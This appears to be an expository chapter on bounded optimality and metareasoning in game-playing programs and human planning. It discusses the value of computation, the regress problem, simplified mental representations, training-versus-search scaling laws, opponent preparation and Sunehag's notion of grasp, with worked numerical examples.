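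A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian considered a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2<sup>26</sup> bits, which can hold at most 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Each program the machine can run has some expected score, so at least one has the highest.

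Like the theorem that every chess position has a definite value, this argument shows that a best program exists without finding it. Nobody could test all those programs, and no known theory identifies the best one. When a new version of Stockfish beats the previous one on the same hardware, that shows the old version wasn't the best possible, but no number of failed attempts to improve the new version would show that it is. Which program is best also depends on the opponents. The program that scores best against grandmasters might set traps that a strong chess program would easily refute.

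The problems that Russell and Subramanian did solve are much simpler. The agent makes a series of separate decisions. For each one it can run procedures from a fixed list, one after another, and it knows each procedure's running time *t*<sub>*i*</sub> and expected quality *q*<sub>*i*</sub>. Their example was a mail-sorting machine that reads a postcode and must send the letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the most accurate procedure that will finish in time. If each second of running time lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount *c*, it runs only the procedure with the highest value of *q*<sub>*i*</sub> − *ct*<sub>*i*</sub>.

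If the deadline is unpredictable, it may be better to run several procedures. Suppose a fast network takes 2 seconds and is right half the time, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 80 per cent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When it arrives, the machine must use the best answer it has.

| Program | Chance of sorting the letter correctly |
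|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Slow network only | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Fast network, then slow network | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.49 |

In the last row, the machine has only the fast answer if the letter arrives between 2 and 7 seconds, and has the slow answer if it arrives later. Russell and Subramanian proved that an algorithm can find the best sequence of *n* procedures in time proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup> times their total running time. In a simulation with 40 networks, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network at the most productive speed, without extra hardware.

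They also showed how to handle deadlines whose distribution is unknown. A program can run the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. The first run long enough to cover the true deadline is less than twice as long as that deadline, and all the earlier runs together take less time than that run. On a machine four times as fast, this program therefore does at least as well as one designed for the actual deadlines, provided it can tell when to stop. Many chess programs similarly search one half-move deep, then two, then three, so that they always have a move ready.

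None of this applies to finding the best chess program. The theorems assume that someone has already listed the procedures and measured their quality, but most of the difficulty in chess is inventing good procedures.

### When more search is worth its cost

A program that is already running still has to decide whether to think further. Frank, in *Rational partial state-graph search*, a survey of search methods, credits Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald with the first principled rule for stopping. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the time it takes. If *Q*(*a*) is the current estimate for move *a* and *Q*′(*a*) is what the estimate will be after more search, this is

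E[max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*′(*a*)] − max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*a*) − cost,

assuming that the estimates are right on average. The program should stop when no available computation has a positive value.

Suppose move A has an estimated value of 0.55 and further search would not change that. Move B looks like 0.50, but more search would show it to be worth either 0.70 or 0.30, with equal chance. Without searching, the program plays A and expects 0.55. If it searches, it plays B when B turns out to be worth 0.70 and A otherwise, so it expects

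½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.625.

The search improves the expected result by 0.075, so it is worth doing if it causes a smaller loss elsewhere. In a timed game, that loss is the reduction in the player's chances from having less time for later moves.

More search would have no value if it could only show B to be worth 0.54 or 0.46, because the program would play A in either case. A program can therefore have no reason to examine a position even when it is very unsure of the position's value.

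The decision to search further should depend on how the program's estimate might change, which can differ from how wrong it is. On some of the Go puzzles that Husna and Müller gave to KataGo, its estimates were badly wrong, but a great deal of extra search did little to correct them. Frank considers this distinction one of Russell and Wefald's fundamental insights, since earlier work had used probabilities to describe a position's true value.

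Russell and Wefald built a game program called MGSS\* on these ideas. To keep the calculation manageable, it judged each step of search as if it would have to move immediately afterwards, which can make a program stop too early. Suppose A is worth 0.55 and B looks like 0.50, and each step of search is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate of B by 0.05. Ignoring the time search takes, one step is worth nothing because it can at best produce a tie. Two steps together are worth 0.0125 because they have a one-in-four chance of raising B to 0.60, but MGSS\* would never take the first because it judges that step on its own.

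According to Frank, MGSS\* played much better than alpha-beta search when both examined the same number of positions. But choosing the positions also took time, so MGSS\* may not have played better when both had the same amount of time. Eric Baum and Warren Smith later designed a method that drops the single-step assumption and handles the probabilities more exactly.

### Deciding what to compute also takes computation

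If a program calculates the value of a search before searching, it should also check whether that calculation is worth the computation. The check also takes computation that may not be worthwhile, which leads to an endless series of checks called the regress problem.

A small example shows that even the first level can take more computation than it is worth. Suppose a search carries a penalty of 0.05 for the computation it uses. It improves the expected result by 0.075 in half of all positions and doesn't improve it in the other half. The program can check which kind of position it is in.

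| Program | Average gain per move |
|---|---|
| Never search | 0 |
| Always search | 0.5 × 0.075 − 0.05 = −0.0125 |
| Check first, if the check costs 0.02 | 0.5 × (0.075 − 0.05) − 0.02 = −0.0075 |
| Check first, if the check costs 0.005 | 0.5 × (0.075 − 0.05) − 0.005 = +0.0075 |

With the expensive check, the best program never searches. With the cheap one, it always checks.

In practice, most programs end the regress with a simple, fixed rule, such as a depth limit or the formula that guides AlphaZero's search. Russell and Wefald also worked out parts of the calculation in advance so that their program could quickly estimate the value of a search. These rules can work well, but they aren't guaranteed to be the best available.

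Russell and Subramanian reply by optimising whole programs instead of individual decisions, an approach called bounded optimality. In 1971 I. J. Good had proposed a standard that takes the time spent deliberating into account. If this means finding the best deliberation for each decision separately, the standard is too demanding. The best deliberation would examine only the few positions that reveal the best move, and finding those positions may be harder than the original problem. With bounded optimality, a designer can see from the table which program has the highest average, and that average already reflects the time spent on any checking. The program doesn't have to work out during the game whether its rule is a good one.

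Finding the program also takes computation, but the designer does this work before the game, and the result can serve many decisions. An hour spent finding a rule that saves one second per move is recovered after 3,600 moves. The designer may also settle for a rule that is better than the last one. The definition then serves as a standard for comparing programs, even though nobody knows how far the current ones fall short of it.

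### Choosing what to represent

Most work on planning assumes that the planner has a full description of the problem and has to limit only how much of it to search. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021; published in *Nature* in 2022) proposes that people also choose which parts of the problem to represent. For example, a chess player working out how to get a knight across the board may consider only the few enemy pieces that could stop it.

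In their model, a simplified representation *c* is a subset of the problem's causes and effects. The planner finds the best plan, π<sub>*c*</sub>, for the simplified problem, but then has to carry it out in the real one. The value of the representation is

VOR(*c*) = U(π<sub>*c*</sub>) − |*c*|,

where U(π<sub>*c*</sub>) is how well the plan works in reality and |*c*| is the number of effects included.

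The researchers tested this with mazes. Each obstacle counts as one effect, blocking movement, and each step loses one point. Suppose obstacle X blocks a 10-step route to the goal, a 14-step route is clear, and obstacle Y is far from both routes.

| Obstacles represented | Plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Take the short route and get stuck at X | Very low |
| X | Take the long route | −14 − 1 = −15 |
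| X and Y | Take the long route | −14 − 2 = −16 |

The best representation includes X and leaves out Y. X matters because it is the reason for taking the long way round, even though the chosen route doesn't pass it. The representation is a poor description of the maze, since it allows paths through Y, and it doesn't meet the condition for an exact abstraction. Leaving out Y does no harm, however, because the plan never goes near it.

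In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through twelve fully visible mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model included. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction.

Someone might notice an obstacle just because it is close to their path. Ho and colleagues therefore designed more mazes with obstacles like X, which affect the plan but are far from the best route. They also replaced the ratings with a memory test, in which people saw two obstacles and said which one had been in the maze. The model predicted both how accurate and how confident people were.

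Two control experiments removed the need to plan. In one, people looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. In the other, they followed a trail of markers along a route that an earlier participant had taken. What people remembered in these controls explained some of the original results, but adding the model still improved the predictions. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them. People tended to uncover the obstacles the model included and to look at them for longer.

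The researchers also compared the model with ten other possible explanations, including ordinary search through routes and distance from the goal. Across nine measures, removing the model from the combined analysis caused the largest or second-largest loss of accuracy. So people's attention depends on what matters to the plan, but on some measures another factor explained more. The results don't show that people choose the best possible representation, and the mazes were small and fully visible.

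The regress also arises in this model, because choosing what to leave out takes computation. To find the best representation of seven obstacles, the researchers' program tried all 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 subsets and solved the maze for each one. That is far more work than solving the full maze once, so people can't be saving effort by searching this way. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this and left open how people find good representations.

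Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest an answer. In their model, a person starts simulating with very few objects in mind. The simulation guides where they look next, and they add an object only when they notice it could affect what follows. In the maze, a planner would imagine taking the short route, notice X, and add it, without considering Y. The model makes useful predictions while representing only a small share of the objects, and it doesn't need to compare whole representations in advance.

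### Whether such models could fail

Theories that explain behaviour as the best use of limited thinking are called resource-rational. An obvious objection is that they can fit almost anything, as an experiment Simon described shows. People had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70 per cent X and 30 per cent O. Always guessing X would be right 70 per cent of the time, but most people guessed X only about 70 per cent of the time, which is right in just 0.7<sup>2</sup> + 0.3<sup>2</sup> = 58 per cent of cases.

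The effort of thinking doesn't seem to explain this, because always guessing X takes less thought. A theorist could reply that most sequences in everyday life do have patterns, so looking for one is usually worthwhile. That may be true, but if theorists can choose what goals, mental effort and typical environment to assume after seeing what people do, no behaviour counts against the theory.

This objection only partly applies to Ho and colleagues' study, because they set the cost at one point per obstacle and registered their predictions in advance. They designed the mazes with distant but important obstacles to distinguish their model from simpler explanations, so the model could have failed. They later tried versions of the model with adjustable amounts of randomness, and others with added habits such as staying near the edge. The added habits improved the fit, but extra adjustable parts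 usually do, so this is weaker evidence than the registered predictions.

This supports one model more than the general approach. If people had remembered different obstacles from those the model predicted, someone could have changed its assumptions about mental effort and kept the idea that people use their thinking efficiently. The general idea would gain more support if the same assumptions, unchanged, also predicted behaviour in quite different tasks.

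### Paying for computation in advance

A game-playing program can use computation to train its network beforehand or to search during a game. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of pieces. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. The existing program MoHex can play perfectly on these boards, so it provides a fixed upper reference point for the networks' ratings.

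On the 9 × 9 board, a program given ten times as much training computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. For example, a program that had needed to examine 64 positions per move would then need only about four. More training can keep reducing the search until it examines only one position per move.

Jones had expected computation during the game to be much more effective than training, but it wasn't. His explanation is that a search has to improve play in only one position, whereas training has to improve it across all the positions that might arise. The benefit of training therefore depends on how often someone uses the network. Suppose the original training took as much computation as searching for a million moves. Training ten times as much adds the computation of searching for nine million moves, but saves fourteen-fifteenths of the search on each later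 move. The savings make up for the extra training after about 9.6 million moves. For a network that will play only a few games, searching more takes less computation overall than training more.

The minimum training needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. "Perfect" here means that the best networks did as well as MoHex in complete games. As with the Nim programs, that doesn't show that they would choose correctly in positions they normally avoid.

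In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found similar regularities for training in Connect Four and Pentago. With a fixed training budget, they got the strongest play by training a large network and stopping well before it had finished improving. If the same pattern held for chess and Go, AlphaZero could have become stronger with a network up to a hundred times larger and the same training time. They cautioned that the pattern might not hold for these much larger games. They also noted that a smaller network needs less computation per move, which may matter more when time is short.

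*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that scaling laws let developers choose a network size that suits their budget before training. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyzed Jones's measurements of search and found that a curve fitted to the smaller searches accurately predicted the results of larger ones.

None of these studies measured how much search a given amount of training replaces in chess. The best searchless Leela network described earlier has about the same rating as AlphaZero with 400 rounds of search. But the two ratings come from separate tournaments, and Leela's network had a better design, so the comparison can't show how much search the training replaced.

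### Preparing for a predictable opponent

A player can also use computation before a game to prepare for a particular opponent. Orton (2021), in *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints*, studied players who have much more time before a game than during it, as chess players do. Before the game, a player can choose some positions, analyse them thoroughly and memorise the best moves. Each memorised position carries a small penalty. During the game, the player uses the memorised moves until an unprepared position comes up, then thinks normally.

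Preparing lines in advance works best against an opponent who always plays the same way. If the opponent's reply in each position is certain, the player can memorise one line and follow it to a winning advantage. If the opponent chooses at random between two replies on each of ten moves, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 lines to prepare. Orton proved more generally that the less random an opponent's play, the fewer positions a stronger method of analysis has to cover to beat it. So when both players can prepare, a weaker player must vary their moves to do well.

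A perfect player has no such need, because chess has no hidden information and the player could announce every reply in advance without helping its opponent. If a limited player's moves are predictable, an opponent can prepare to exploit its mistakes, as the programs trained to beat KataGo did.

Orton tested the idea with Stockfish. Both sides had 10 milliseconds per move, but one could prepare positions in advance, spending 50 milliseconds on each. The other side varied its moves by an adjustable amount. If two moves differed in value by a fifth of a pawn, for instance, it might choose the better one 88 per cent of the time at a low setting and 55 per cent at a higher one.

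Preparation was very effective against predictable play and less effective as randomness increased. Once the randomness setting exceeded the equivalent of about one pawn, the harm from choosing worse moves outweighed the benefit of being unpredictable. White gained more from preparation than Black, partly because White already has an advantage and partly because Black has to memorise more lines to prepare equally far ahead. To limit the computation, Orton considered only Stockfish's two best moves in each position and used a rough test for a winning advantage, so the point at which more randomness becomes harmful may differ in full games.

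Opponents who prepare for a chess program will change their play in response to it. This complicates the search for a bounded-optimal program, because Russell and Subramanian's definition takes the environment as given.

### Performance at every budget

Bounded optimality describes the best program for one machine. To compare existing programs, it is also useful to know how each performs with different amounts of computation. Sunehag calls this a system's grasp. For a given task, let λ be a limit on the length of any additional information that the system receives, and let *w* be its work budget. Its grasp is

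G(λ, *w*) is the set of performance levels a system can reach with at most λ symbols of information and at most *w* units of work.

The information given to a program has to stay fixed because a hint can replace computation. A program that looks for a 20-digit binary password by testing one candidate at a time may need 2<sup>20</sup> tests, or about a million. Each digit revealed halves this number, so after ten digits the program needs at most 1,024. Similarly, a chess program told to consider a rook sacrifice may seem to evaluate the position better than one that had to find the move itself.

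One system's grasp of a problem dominates another's if the first system can reach every level of performance the second can, with no more computation. Often neither dominates. For example, program A might perform better with little computation and program B with a lot.

| Positions examined per move | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 | 1500 |
| 100 | 2300 | 2300 |
| 10,000 | 2400 | 2700 |

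A comparison at only one budget would hide this. Russell and Subramanian had already used similar curves, which show the quality of an agent's answer if the agent is interrupted at a given time. Sunehag adds the limit on information and treats acquiring an ability as a separate task from using it. For example, a program with the seven-piece chess tables can play those endings perfectly with almost no work, but generating the tables took five months.

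Whether such a resource is worth having depends on future use. Suppose it costs *C* to build and κ per game to maintain, and saves Δ per game. In the same units, it pays after *H* games if

*H*(Δ − κ) > *C*.

Suppose an opening book takes 1,000 units of computation to build and 1 unit per game to maintain, and saves 3 units in each game that uses it. If every game uses it, the book breaks even after 500 games. If players needed it only in games 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the total saving would grow so slowly that maintenance would eventually exceed it, and it would be better to discard the book.

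Understanding a problem better doesn't require a large store of past results. Sunehag describes a cellular automaton in which each cell becomes 1 if it and its right-hand neighbour differ, and 0 if they are the same. Simulating the steps directly takes 524,800 updates to find the value of one cell after 1,024 steps. But when the number of steps is a power of two, the effects of the cells in between cancel out, so the answer depends only on whether the cell and the one 1,024 places to its right differed at the start. A short program that uses this rule gives the same answers with far less work, although someone still has to do the separate work of discovering and proving the rule.

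Grasp is difficult to measure exactly. A successful run shows that a system can do a task with a certain amount of work, but it might have needed less with different instructions of the same length. Finding the minimum requires ruling out every way of succeeding with less work within the information limit. The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. For example, a chess program's opening book could be counted as part of the program or as outside help. Published comparisons of language models usually plot scores against token counts or price, which only roughly track the work involved.
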